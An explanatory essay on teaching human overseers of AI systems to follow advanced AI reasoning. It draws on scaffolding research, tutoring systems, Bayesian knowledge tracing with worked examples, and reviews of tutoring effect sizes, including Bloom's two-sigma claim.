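# Teaching human overseers to follow AI reasoning beyond their own level

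## The problem and the ideas from teaching that bear on it

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person, called the overseer, judges, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Overseers include radiologists who confirm a machine's reading of a scan and programmers who decide whether to accept code that an AI agent wrote. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions. These laws do little good unless overseers can tell sound work from unsound.

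AI systems now produce proofs, programs and plans that the people responsible for them cannot follow. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, human experts answer about 65% correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, gives these figures and argues that overseers keep their competence by practising the very work that AI takes over. Its evidence for lost skill is thin, consisting mostly of flight-simulator studies in which pilots trusted faulty automation, and an imagined lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts without drafting any. But even an overseer who loses no skill still falls behind a system that improves every few months.

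One response is to teach the overseer. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model do the teaching itself, over a long conversation in which it builds up a picture of what the person knows. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chess system that infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then sets puzzles at the limit of the player's understanding. The older ideas behind this proposal come from research on how adults help children and, later, on how software helps students.

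### Correct answers, clear explanations and capable people

Suppose an AI agent rewrites part of a bank's payment software and an engineer must approve the change. Tests may show that the new code works, and the agent may write an explanation that the engineer finds clear. But neither the tests nor the engineer's sense of clarity shows whether they could predict what the code does with an unusual input, or catch a broken version next week. In mathematics, a proof checker can go further than tests and supply a certificate, a machine-checkable guarantee that a result is correct, without anyone understanding why the result holds.

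Teaching aims at that new ability. Researchers measure it as a learning gain, the improvement from a test before the teaching to an unaided test after it. It matters that the second test is unaided, because help can improve performance without improving learning. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments where this happened. Students with an AI assistant did better during practice but worse once they lost it. Novice programmers with a code generator wrote more working code but learned no more than others. In one comparison, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that could not write code both raised scores on the task, but neither increased what the students knew.

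Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) worried that students who use science software with the right vocabulary built into its menus might likewise produce work that only looks like understanding. An overseer who nods at each line of a fluent explanation could also be responding to cues without following the reasoning, and might not know it.

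### Scaffolding

In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross published a study of an adult teaching young children to build a pyramid from wooden blocks. According to Structural Learning's *Scaffolding in Education*, there were thirty children, aged three to five. Each child had to join 21 blocks by pegs and holes into levels of different sizes, then stack the levels from largest to smallest. The adult took charge of only what the child could not yet manage. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this kind of help scaffolding, after the temporary structure that builders put up and later take down.

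The pyramid itself hardly mattered, since the tutor could have built one alone. As Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, explains, the tutor was after a change in how the child understood the task, so that the child would need less help the next time. Wood, Bruner and Ross sorted what the tutor did into six functions:

- recruitment, which means getting the child interested in the task
- reduction in degrees of freedom, or cutting down the choices the child faces (in the early studies mothers would often rest a hand over a block to hide it)
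- direction maintenance, keeping the child at work on the goal
- marking critical features, such as a mismatch between what the child has built and what would fit
- frustration control
- demonstration, in which the tutor shows an idealised version of the solution for the child to imitate

Most of these apply easily to an adult reading a machine's proof. Reducing the degrees of freedom might mean working through a special case first, and marking a critical feature might mean pointing to the one line in four hundred that introduces the new idea.

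Wood, Bruner and Ross also held that "comprehension of the solution must precede production", meaning that a child has to be able to recognise a solution before producing one. For a child learning to build pyramids, recognition is only a stage, and a schoolteacher would not be satisfied with it. An overseer's job is largely recognition, so an overseer might reasonably stop once they can judge a certain kind of argument, even if they still can't invent one.

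Where should the help go? The usual answer comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose zone of proximal development covers the tasks that a learner can do with guidance but not yet without it. Vygotsky defined it as a distance, from the level a child shows when solving problems alone to the higher level the same child reaches with an adult or a more able peer. Two children with equal scores on an unaided test can have quite different zones, as Pea notes, and Vygotsky thought the aided level the better guide to what to teach next. For an overseer, the zone excludes AI output that the person can already check alone, and also output that no available explanation would bring within reach. The outer edge depends partly on the helper, so a better explainer can move it. (The 1976 paper did not refer to Vygotsky at all. The educational researcher Courtney Cazden made the connection explicit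 three years later.)

Hou and colleagues name three properties that distinguish scaffolding from other kinds of help. Contingency means the tutor adjusts the help to what the learner has just shown. Fading means the tutor gradually withdraws that help. Transfer of responsibility means the learner takes over the decisions the tutor used to make, presumably including whether something has gone wrong.

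In contingent teaching, the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 keynote, describes five levels of help for the pyramid. The tutor begins with a general prompt ("You have a go"), then makes a specific suggestion, such as looking for the next biggest blocks. If that fails, the tutor points while speaking, then narrows the next action to a choice between two, and finally demonstrates it. When a child succeeds with pointing, the tutor should try words alone at the next difficulty. Wood treats each move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs. However, he says that when a learner is stuck, tutors often repeat what they have already said in more detail, which obscures the message.

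The evidence for the rule is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues taught 32 three-year-olds to build the pyramid, using four methods with eight children each. The children who received contingent help did best when they later worked alone. But Stone points out that nobody had tested the children beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. Smit and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds in *What it takes to tutor*, a preregistered study. Contingent help made no difference to how well the children did alone, even though the tutors followed their instructions about as accurately as the original ones had (68.9% against 70%).

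Other experiments came out better for contingency. Stone describes one by Day and Cordon in which third graders who received calibrated help with a balance-scale problem learned faster and retained more than those who did not. The replication's null result casts doubt on the claim that adjusting help from moment to moment beats other ways of giving it, at least for small children working with blocks. It doesn't show that tutoring fails, because every child in the replication got some form of instruction. Wood thought contingency mattered mainly for learners who struggle, since some children learn well with almost any teaching. An overseer facing reasoning above their own level is almost by definition a struggling learner, which is a reason to try the rule but not strong evidence that it will work.

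### Help that fades and help that stays

Pea reserves the word scaffolding for help that fades. When the help is permanent, he speaks of distributed intelligence, meaning that the person and the tool accomplish the task as one system. It then makes little sense to ask what the person could do alone. Nobody expects airline passengers to learn to fly unaided, or scientists who study global warming to give up their visualisation software once they understand the idea. Pea jokingly imagines a history in which educators designed the personal computer and insisted that every user eventually manage without it.

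Pea argues that people should decide whether to fade support by weighing the risk of losing the tool against the effort of learning to do the task without it. The case for fading gets weaker as tools become available everywhere and all the time, and Pea calls fading "a somewhat Puritanical concept".

By that reasoning, an overseer who will never spend a working day without AI has little reason to learn anything unaided. But Pea was considering the loss of a tool, while an overseer has to worry about a tool that is present and fluent but wrong. If the overseer and the AI form one joint system and the overseer only agrees, nothing in that system independently checks the AI's output.

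The World Economic Forum piece goes to the other extreme, and its test is whether the overseer could still do the whole job without the AI. Nobody could pass this test for work that no human could have done in the first place, and it also seems stricter than oversight needs. By Pea's reasoning, an overseer can keep using a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker for life, because the risk of losing them is small and other people can test them independently. But the AI's help has to fade for the judgements themselves: what a claim means, whether it answers the question asked, and where it would break if it were false. This is because a person who can make those judgements only while the AI under review suggests them is not overseeing it.

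### How an intelligent tutoring system works

An intelligent tutoring system is software that tracks what a learner knows and responds to their work, often step by step. VanLehn argues in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* that these systems differ greatly inside but behave in much the same way, as two loops, one inside the other.

The outer loop chooses the next task. In a simple system, the learner picks from a menu or works through a fixed sequence. Under mastery learning, the system keeps setting tasks from one unit until the learner has mastered it. The most elaborate common design keeps a student model, which estimates how well the learner knows each piece of the material. The system might then choose a problem that requires many pieces the learner already knows and only two new ones, which approximates working in the learner's zone of proximal development.

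The inner loop runs once for each step the learner takes within the task. Say a student has reached 2.3x = 42.45 and types x = 18.45. The answer to two decimal places is 18.46, so the system marks the step as wrong, and it can add a remark about rounding if its designers planned for rounding errors. It can also give a hint about the next step if the student asks. The system uses each step to update the student model, which the outer loop uses to select the next problem.

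Sherlock, a system that trained Air Force technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics, is the closest of VanLehn's examples to oversight work. It interrupted only when a trainee was about to do something dangerous. Afterwards, it showed the trainee's steps beside an expert's. Instructors at two bases disagreed about which steps were correct because they valued time and spare parts differently, so Sherlock's messages described the trade-off instead of calling a step wrong.

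All of this requires software that can reliably judge whatever step the learner takes and produce a good next one. Designers have to decide what happens when a step matches nothing in the system. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, widely used in schools, treats such a step as an error, while a tutor for the database language SQL treats it as correct, on the theory that students sometimes find solutions nobody anticipated.

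### Reading an effect size

Studies of teaching use different tests, so researchers put their results on a common scale. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. If tutored learners average 65 points and untutored learners 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then

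effect size = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5.

When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 moves an average learner from the 50th percentile of untutored learners to about the 69th, and an effect of 1.0 to about the 84th.

The divisor can make an effect size misleading. If a group of specialists whose scores have a standard deviation of only 5 makes the same five-point gain, the effect size doubles to 1.0, though nobody has learned any more. Very small groups can also produce extreme values. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, calls the effects from the 1978 pyramid experiment implausibly huge. An effect size also compares learners with one another rather than with the level a job requires, so an overseer could gain half a standard deviation and still be unable to follow the proof.

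### How an overseer differs from a pupil

In the classic research, somebody knew the answer. Wood designed the pyramid himself, and Andes, a tutoring system for college physics, solves each new problem before any student sees it and alerts the problem's author if it can't. An overseer of advanced AI may have no human teacher who knows the answer. Without one, nobody can confirm that a simplified explanation is still true, or tell whether a learner's unexpected step is a blunder or an insight. The only available tutor may be the AI whose work the overseer is checking. Kim and colleagues concede that knowledge beyond human level is hard to validate directly and that their proposal relies on a cooperative model. A certificate would show whether the result is correct, but not whether the accompanying explanation describes the real reason.

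Even a tutor who knows the task completely can be surprised. Wood invented a toy made of 21 blocks that fit together into a pyramid, and he reports that after more than 600 children had worked with it, he still saw new ways of building it. He could at least look at the result and see that it was a pyramid.

An overseer's material also keeps getting harder, whereas the toy stayed the same from one lesson to the next. Once a child could build the toy, the tutor could stop helping for good. But a new model may put the work out of reach of an overseer who had only just caught up, and help that a tutor rightly withdrew may be necessary again within months. Progress therefore has to be measured by comparing how fast the person learns with how fast the work gets harder. If the work gets harder faster than the person learns, even excellent teaching only slows the widening of the gap, and the overseer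 will have to choose which parts of the work to keep up with.

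## Setting the target and finding where the overseer stands

When an overseer chooses which parts of the work to keep up with, it helps to choose tasks instead of subjects. For example, an engineer can learn to predict what a payment system will do with a refund in Japanese yen, and an examiner can mark the answer. The goal that the engineer should "understand the payment system" is too vague to be much use to a teacher. After choosing the task, the next step is to measure how far the person is from being able to do it.

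### Five abilities and the duties they support

Some oversight duties need only a little of the AI's reasoning, and others need nearly all of it. These abilities run roughly from least to most:

| Ability | How to test it | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Check a single step | Show one line and what it relies on, and ask whether it follows | Spot-checking |
| Predict what the system will do in a new case | Describe an unseen input and ask for the outcome before running it | Deciding where to use the system |
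| Find a planted error | Break sound work in one place and ask where the fault is | Approving or rejecting work |
| Rebuild the argument | Take the AI's explanation away and ask for the main steps and why each is there | Correcting work, and recovering after a failure |
| Contest a decision | Present a recommendation with a hidden weakness and ask for the case against it | Overruling or stopping the system |

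The engineer who must approve an AI agent's changes to a bank's payment software might check a single step by reading the line that rounds a fee and deciding whether it rounds the right way. That is enough for spot checks, but it won't catch faults in how parts of the code interact. For example, two functions might each round correctly but lose a penny when one passes its result to the other.

To predict what a machine will do, a person needs a working picture of the whole. Kim and colleagues propose prediction as a test of whether a person has learned a machine's concept. The person says how the machine would classify new examples, and the tester compares this with what the machine does. The tester needs to know only the machine's answer, not the right one, so the test is usable even for reasoning beyond human level. But because it doesn't check whether the machine is right, passing it can't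 justify approval. An engineer might predict exactly what the software will do with a refund in yen without realising that the software is wrong.

To approve work, a person only has to recognize whether it is sound, and asking them to find a planted error tests this directly. But when the software fails and the agent's own explanation is in doubt, someone has to reconstruct the reasoning, such as why the program locks an account before moving money and what would happen in the other order. Contesting a decision adds a social task, because the engineer must give a release manager reasons to hold back a change that has passed every test.

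The order is only approximate. For example, a nurse who notices that a scan belongs to the wrong patient can rightly stop the process without following any of the AI's diagnosis.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

How little can an overseer understand before oversight becomes a formality? Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the boundary the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They define it as the least understanding of the task that a person must keep, in a given field and role and with AI assistance, for their oversight to remain meaningful. Below it the person still approves decisions but can no longer govern them. The threshold has three parts:

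- verification, the ability to look for unsupported steps and contradictions that fluent language hides
- reconstruction, the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, with its assumptions and trade-offs, without an automated summary
- boundary awareness, the ability to see that evidence is missing or the risk too uncertain, and to halt the task or pass it to someone else

Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one part cannot make up for failure in another. Their standard is less demanding than the World Economic Forum's, under which the overseer should still be able to do the whole job alone. They don't require a developer to remember a programming language's syntax, but the developer must be able to reason about invariants, the conditions that must stay true whatever the program does. A doctor may diagnose with AI help but must be able to list possible diagnoses and notice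 when the evidence contradicts one. The proposed tests include finding bugs planted in code and errors planted in patients' charts without assistance. If people can't do this, the institution should redesign how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can meet it.

The proposal has no supporting data and sets no numerical targets, such as what share of planted errors an overseer should find or how quickly they should be able to rebuild an argument. Its central claim is that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a critical point, but the curve illustrating this is not based on measurements. If oversight declines gradually, there is no natural threshold to discover, and institutions will have to choose one as they choose a pass mark.

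The paper is also unclear about whether overseers must be able to reconstruct the AI's reasoning, which matters most when that reasoning is above human level. Its abstract says the threshold "does not require full reasoning reconstruction", but a later passage makes oversight depend on the person "being able to replicate that reasoning" when the system is unavailable or wrong. The strict reading, like the World Economic Forum's test, would rule out overseeing any work beyond human ability. The looser reading is more useful, but someone still has to decide whether an outline of the proof is enough.

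An institution could calculate what share of faults its overseer needs to catch. Suppose the bank's AI agent submits 1,000 changes a month and 20 of them contain a serious fault. If tests with planted errors show that the engineer catches 60% of such faults, about eight get through. A bank that can tolerate two a month needs an engineer who catches 90%. But if a better agent makes only five serious faults a month, the engineer who catches 60% already meets the limit. So the threshold depends on the system as well as the person, and has to be recalculated when either changes. This calculation probably makes the better agent look safer than it is, since the faults it still makes may be the hardest to see. Lin and colleagues add that when failures are rare, people get less practice at catching them.

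### Why asking people is not enough

Asking overseers what they know is quick but unreliable. People judge their knowledge by how familiar a subject feels, and reading fluent explanations all day makes it feel familiar (the overconfidence experiments described later support this). They are also unaware of some gaps in their knowledge. A programmer who has never heard of race conditions, faults that appear only when two processes run at the same moment, can't report being unable to spot them. Self-ratings are also hard to compare, because two engineers with the same knowledge may rate themselves 70 and 40 out of 100.

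Researchers tend to use tests to find out what people know. In *KnowSim*, a study of how well AI assistants match their explanations to their users, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) first used a ten-question test to sort participants into novice, intermediate and advanced. Such a test shows a person's overall level, but a teacher also needs to know what the person is missing, and watching them work is a better way to find that out.

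### Comparing a learner's steps with a model

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes software that does this for novice programmers. The software has several hundred rules for writing programs, which let it solve every exercise alongside the student. At each step, it looks for a rule that would produce what the student has just entered. For example, an early exercise in Lisp asks for a command that returns c from the list (c d e). The student enters "car", the function that returns the first item, and then types the list. Each of those two steps is evidence about a different rule.

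Software that has only the correct rules can detect a wrong step, but it also needs a list of faulty steps to identify why the step is wrong. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics questions whose wrong answers are labelled with the misconception behind them. One question gives the price of six pencils as £1.50 and asks for the price of three. A student who answers "0.75p" has halved the price correctly but confused pounds with pence, so more practice at division would not help.

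The same distinction matters for overseers, because two people who make the same mistake may need different lessons. Suppose two people approve a faulty proof that applies a theorem about finite sets to an infinite one. One of them didn't know that the theorem only holds for finite sets. The other knew, but didn't notice that the set in the proof was infinite.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

A right answer may be luck and a wrong one may be carelessness, so the software shouldn't conclude much from either. Corbett and Anderson had it keep, for every rule, an estimate of the probability that the student has learned that rule, and update the estimate after each step. The method is now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, and Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994) is the paper that later work cites for it. It uses four numbers for each skill:

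- the prior, p, is the probability that the person has the skill before the first question
- the slip rate, s, is the probability of a wrong answer from someone who has the skill
- the guess rate, g, is the probability of a right answer from someone who lacks it
- the learning rate, t, is the probability that someone who lacks the skill picks it up from one practice opportunity

After a right answer, the probability that the person had the skill when answering is

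q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].

The top line is the probability of having the skill and answering correctly. The bottom line adds the probability of lacking the skill and guessing correctly. After a wrong answer, the formula is

q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The person may also have learned something from the question, so the software raises the estimate slightly before the next one:

new p = q + (1 − q)t.

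With a prior of 0.3, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.15, one right answer gives q = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the allowance for learning brings the estimate to 0.71. A second right answer raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. Corbett and Anderson counted a rule as mastered at 0.95, so the overseer has mastered it after three right answers. If the third answer is wrong instead, the estimate drops from 0.93 to 0.68.

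If the questions only ask whether to approve or reject a piece of work, someone who knows nothing will be right half the time, so the guess rate is 0.5. The last column of the table shows the same test without any allowance for learning.

| Right answers in a row | Guess rate 0.2 | Guess rate 0.5 | Guess rate 0.5, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
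| 2 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 6 | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 7 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With approve-or-reject questions, it takes five right answers to pass 0.95 instead of three, and part of that rise comes from the formula's assumption that people learn as they go, rather than from evidence. A learning rate near zero is more realistic for an exam without feedback. At that rate, approve-or-reject questions need seven right answers in a row, while questions with a guess rate of 0.2 still need only three.

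The formula's inputs matter as much as the formula itself. *pyBKT* (2021), a free software library, estimates these inputs from records of past answers. An institution without such records has to guess them, and should check whether different guesses would change its conclusions.

### What the formula implies for testing overseers

If we ignore learning, each right answer multiplies the odds that a person has the skill by (1 − s) / g, where s is the chance that someone with the skill answers wrong and g is the chance that someone without it guesses right. If s is 0.1, the multiplier is 4.5 when g is 0.2 and 1.8 for approve-or-reject questions, where g is 0.5.

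Suppose nine out of ten items are sound, as they might be in real work. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 90% of the time, so the guess rate is 0.9. With a slip rate of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and a right answer provides no evidence of skill. Many workplaces have a long history of approvals that mostly turned out fine, but this provides almost no evidence about whether the overseer could have caught a faulty item. A test should therefore include plenty of faulty items and score sound and faulty items separately.

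Asking for more than a verdict also helps. If the overseer must point to the faulty line among twenty, the guess rate falls to about 0.05 and the multiplier rises to 18. Two right answers are enough to pass 0.95, even with no allowance for learning. Asking for a prediction, or for the reason a step fails, also lowers the guess rate. These questions take longer to mark, but the overseer has to answer far fewer of them.

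A mark of 0.95 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies to only one skill. If following an argument takes ten separate skills and an overseer scores 0.95 on each, the chance of having all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

### What a mastery score misses

Corbett and Anderson checked their method on 25 college students learning Lisp. Everyone did 40 required exercises, and the tutor then set extra ones, 23 on average, until its estimate for every rule reached 0.95. The estimates predicted quite well which steps students would get right (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). But students who had needed more exercises did worse on the final quiz (a correlation of −0.44), which shouldn't have happened if they had all truly mastered the rules.

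Part of the reason may be that the tutor used the same four numbers for everyone, and so overestimated the students who learned slowly. A more worrying possibility is that some students learned a rule that worked in the early exercises but was not the one their teachers had in mind. Early exercises used simple lists, which a student can handle with an everyday idea of what a list is. Later ones used lists inside other lists, where that idea no longer works. Corbett and Anderson acknowledge that they could track how students manipulated symbols but not, directly, whether students understood what they were doing.

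An overseer could pass a test in the same way. If the planted errors tend to be in recently edited lines, the overseer can learn to look there and reach 0.95 without following any of the code.

The method also makes simplifying assumptions, which *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) spells out: a person either has a skill or lacks it, never forgets it, and gains nothing on one skill from learning another. For overseers, the assumption about forgetting is the most dangerous, because someone may go months without meeting a certain kind of argument. A score from last spring should count for less than one from last week, but the formula can't account for that.

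Later methods drop some of these assumptions. Deep knowledge tracing trains a neural network on many students' answers. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that it learns the links between skills from the data. The method needs a great many answers.

### How well language models estimate what a person knows

A language model could in principle skip all of this and judge a person's knowledge from ordinary conversation, but so far language models have not been good at it. The AI teacher that Kim and colleagues imagine would have to judge knowledge this way.

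Small specialised models have beaten general language models at predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that knowledge-tracing models with under a million parameters were right 72–73% of the time, while three general models managed 59–67%. Predicting only from how often other students got each question right scored 66.5%, so the general models did about as well or worse despite having information about the individual student. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, got a similar result with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They also found that its estimate of a student's mastery sometimes fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. Corbett and Anderson's formulas cannot lower the estimate after a right answer as long as someone with the skill is more likely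 to answer correctly than someone without it.

These were small or older models, and today's best would probably do better, but one of the errors would be serious in any tutor. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, which mostly predicted success. It correctly predicted 85.4% of the answers that students got right but only 12.6% of those they got wrong. A tutor with that bias would tell overseers they were ready when they weren't.

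Free conversation gives a model less evidence of what a person knows than test answers do. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models the workplace chat of 27 people and asked them to estimate what each person knew. The estimates were off by 21 to 33 points on a 100-point scale, and more messages didn't help beyond a minimum. Answering 50 every time would be off by 25 on average if the true values were spread evenly over the scale. The estimates were compared with participants' ratings of themselves, so some of the error may come from those ratings. In *RecQuest* (2025), models sorted users by their knowledge of a subject, using their conversations with a recommendation system, and the best model was right 52% of the time. Few single remarks showed how much a person knew, and the clues were scattered over many turns.

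The newest evidence comes from *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring and diagnosed why each student had gone wrong. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Each model's agreement with the human verdict was between 0.52 and 0.60. The models agreed with each other much more, at 0.76 to 0.78, because they made the same mistakes. Their most common error was to diagnose a gap in the student's understanding of the concept when the real problem was something else. A newer model set to maximum reasoning did no better.

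The models also concluded less often than the human judges that there was too little evidence for a diagnosis (9–10% of cases, compared with 21%). When one recording cut off halfway through a division that the student had done correctly up to that point, all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

The two human judges agreed with each other at only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so the task is hard for anyone. Still, the result shows that an institution that asks three models whether an overseer understands something, and gets the same answer from each, has not obtained three independent opinions.

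Teaching is wasted when the teacher misjudges what the learner already knows. Lee and colleagues ran nine language models as assistants to simulated users and tracked every idea the assistants explained. For novices, 65% of the explained ideas were out of reach or came faster than the user could absorb them, while advanced users already knew 89% of the ideas explained to them. When real people compared assistants, the simulation matched the direction of their preferences in only about three cases out of four, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the pattern is what one would expect from a teacher who doesn't know the pupil's level.

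Splitting the work between a language model and a simple formula looks more promising. The model could read an overseer's free-form answers and decide which skill each one relates to, while the formula keeps the running estimate, which anyone can inspect. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) reports that in earlier research, language models combined with knowledge tracing estimated what students knew from dialogue better than knowledge tracing alone.

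### When no expert has written the list

All these methods need a list of skills. People who could program wrote the programming tutor's several hundred rules. For reasoning beyond human level, no expert knows which skills are needed, so nobody can write the list in advance.

A language model might write the list. In Lee and colleagues' study, a model read a reference answer to each question, extracted the ideas needed to understand it, and marked which ideas depended on which. For a new machine-made proof, the proof could serve as the reference. But a list made this way covers only the reasoning on the page. If the explanation leaves out the real reason why a method works, so will the list. A model may also omit a step that is trivial for it but confuses people. One reason for concern is that every model Worden and colleagues tested did worse than chance at picking which of two questions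 better separated strong students from weak ones.

If people who have supposedly mastered every skill on the list still can't follow a certain step, the list is missing something. Corbett and Anderson used failed predictions this way after a study in which their estimates correlated only 0.47 with students' results. They changed the rules where the predictions had failed, for example by separating simple lists from lists inside lists, and gave each rule its own four numbers. In the next study, the correlation was 0.71.

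This kind of repair needs someone who can mark the answers, but that person doesn't have to know already which skills matter. In mathematics, a proof checker can do some of the marking, because it can confirm that an altered proof no longer works. For a business plan or a medical policy, there may be nothing comparable. The repair also needs many learners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained their models on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students, while only three or four people might be trying to follow a new proof.

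With so few learners, it may be better to skip a full list and test the abilities directly on the AI's work. The tester can divide the argument into steps, ask the overseer at each one to predict what comes next or to find an altered line, and note the first step the overseer gets wrong. This shows where in the argument to start looking, and so where the teaching should begin, though it doesn't reveal which idea the overseer lacks.

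## Estimating how much tutoring can teach

Once an institution knows where its overseers stop being able to follow the AI's reasoning, it has to judge whether teaching can fix the problem in the time available. If it can't, the institution needs to redesign the job. Decades of research on tutoring, mostly of school and college students, give a rough idea of what to expect, though the most famous figure is also the most misleading.

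### Bloom's two standard deviations

Bloom (1984), an educational psychologist, claimed in *The 2 Sigma Problem* that one-to-one tutoring raises students' results by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. Bloom challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that worked as well, and developers of tutoring software have promised them ever since. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, promoted an AI tutor in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

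The evidence came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, which Education Next's 2024 article *Two-Sigma Tutoring* revisits. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in grades 4, 5 and 8 to one of three kinds of teaching for three weeks. Some had ordinary whole-class lessons. Others had whole-class lessons with mastery learning, which added quizzes and feedback on what they had missed. The rest had a tutor as well as mastery learning, and those who scored below 80% or 90% on a quiz got corrections and then a new quiz.

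The tutored children scored two standard deviations above the ordinary classes. Children who had mastery learning without a tutor scored 1.1 above the ordinary classes, so the tutor accounts for about 0.9. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, attribute 1.2 to mastery learning and 0.8 to the tutor. The retests seem to have mattered a lot. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored children scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first.

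Other features of the experiments favoured the tutored children. Those in Burke's study got about an hour more teaching each week than the ordinary classes, and the tutors had special training in giving feedback. Anania and Burke chose probability and map-making as subjects because the children didn't know them, and the final test covered only what they had just learned. Large effects are easier to produce when learners are new to the subject and the test is narrow.

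Nobody has found that tutoring usually works this well. A 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik covered 65 studies, only one of which reported an effect of two standard deviations. The average was 0.33 standard deviations according to Education Next and 0.40 according to Kulik and Fletcher. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average of 0.37, and none reached two. According to Education Next, about a third of a standard deviation is typical for an intense, well-designed programme judged by a broad test. That moves an average learner to about the 63rd percentile.

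Minimal tutoring does much worse. When four American school districts paid for about half an hour of private tutoring a week per student, only Chicago's students benefited, by 0.06 standard deviations. Some Chicago high schools later tutored students in pairs for 45 minutes every school day, and mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations.

About half of the effect Anania and Burke found came from quizzes, feedback and retests, which don't need a personal tutor. An institution could set those up for its overseers even if it had no AI tutor it trusted.

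### Effects depend on the comparison

An effect size for tutoring depends on what the comparison group was doing. This explains much of the disagreement between reviews.

VanLehn's influential 2011 review covered ten studies of human tutoring and, by Kulik and Fletcher's count, 28 studies of intelligent tutoring systems. It compared tutored students with students who had no tutoring, and sorted the software by how closely it follows the student's work. In VanLehn's 2012 slides about the review, a student using answer-based tutoring solves the problem on paper, types in only the answer, and gets hints and feedback. Step-based tutoring responds to each line of working, and substep-based tutoring also asks about the reasoning behind a line.

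The slides set out a common belief that tutoring gets more effective as the tutor interacts more often, with human tutors the best of all. VanLehn's results fit this only up to a point. Answer-based tutoring had an effect of 0.31, step-based tutoring 0.76 and human tutoring 0.79, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a page that summarises the review. So responding to each step was worth a good deal more than marking the answer, but a human tutor added almost nothing beyond that. (Without Anania's study, the human figure drops to 0.68.)

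Substep-based tutoring scored only 0.40, even though it follows the student most closely. Kulik and Fletcher trace this to the comparison groups. In several of those studies, the comparison students read text made from the tutor's own dialogues or watched recordings of other people being tutored. The tutor's average benefit over such groups was only 0.18. Compared with ordinary teaching, substep-based tutors averaged 0.63 and step-based tutors 0.60.

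This matters for overseers because an AI that can hold a tutoring conversation can also write an explanation. If most of the benefit comes from good content, a well-written text might teach nearly as much as the conversation, and an institution could check the text once and give it to everyone. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from six reports and most of the tutoring lasted no more than a few hours.

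Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, show most clearly how much the estimated effect of tutoring depends on what it is compared with. They combined 107 comparisons involving 14,321 people and found an average effect of 0.41. They separately analysed nine further comparisons with groups who got no teaching.

| What the other group had | Comparisons | Effect of the tutoring software |
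|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 9 | 1.23 |
| Other educational software | 15 | 0.57 |
| Lessons in a large group | 66 | 0.44 |
| A textbook or workbook | 17 | 0.36 |
| Teaching in a small group | 4 | 0.05 |
| A human tutor | 5 | −0.11 |

The last two results rest on only nine comparisons and could easily be chance, so the software may be somewhat better or worse than a person. But the gap between 1.23 and 0.36 is large. Anyone selling a course for overseers can truthfully quote the higher figure if the course was tested against people who learned nothing.

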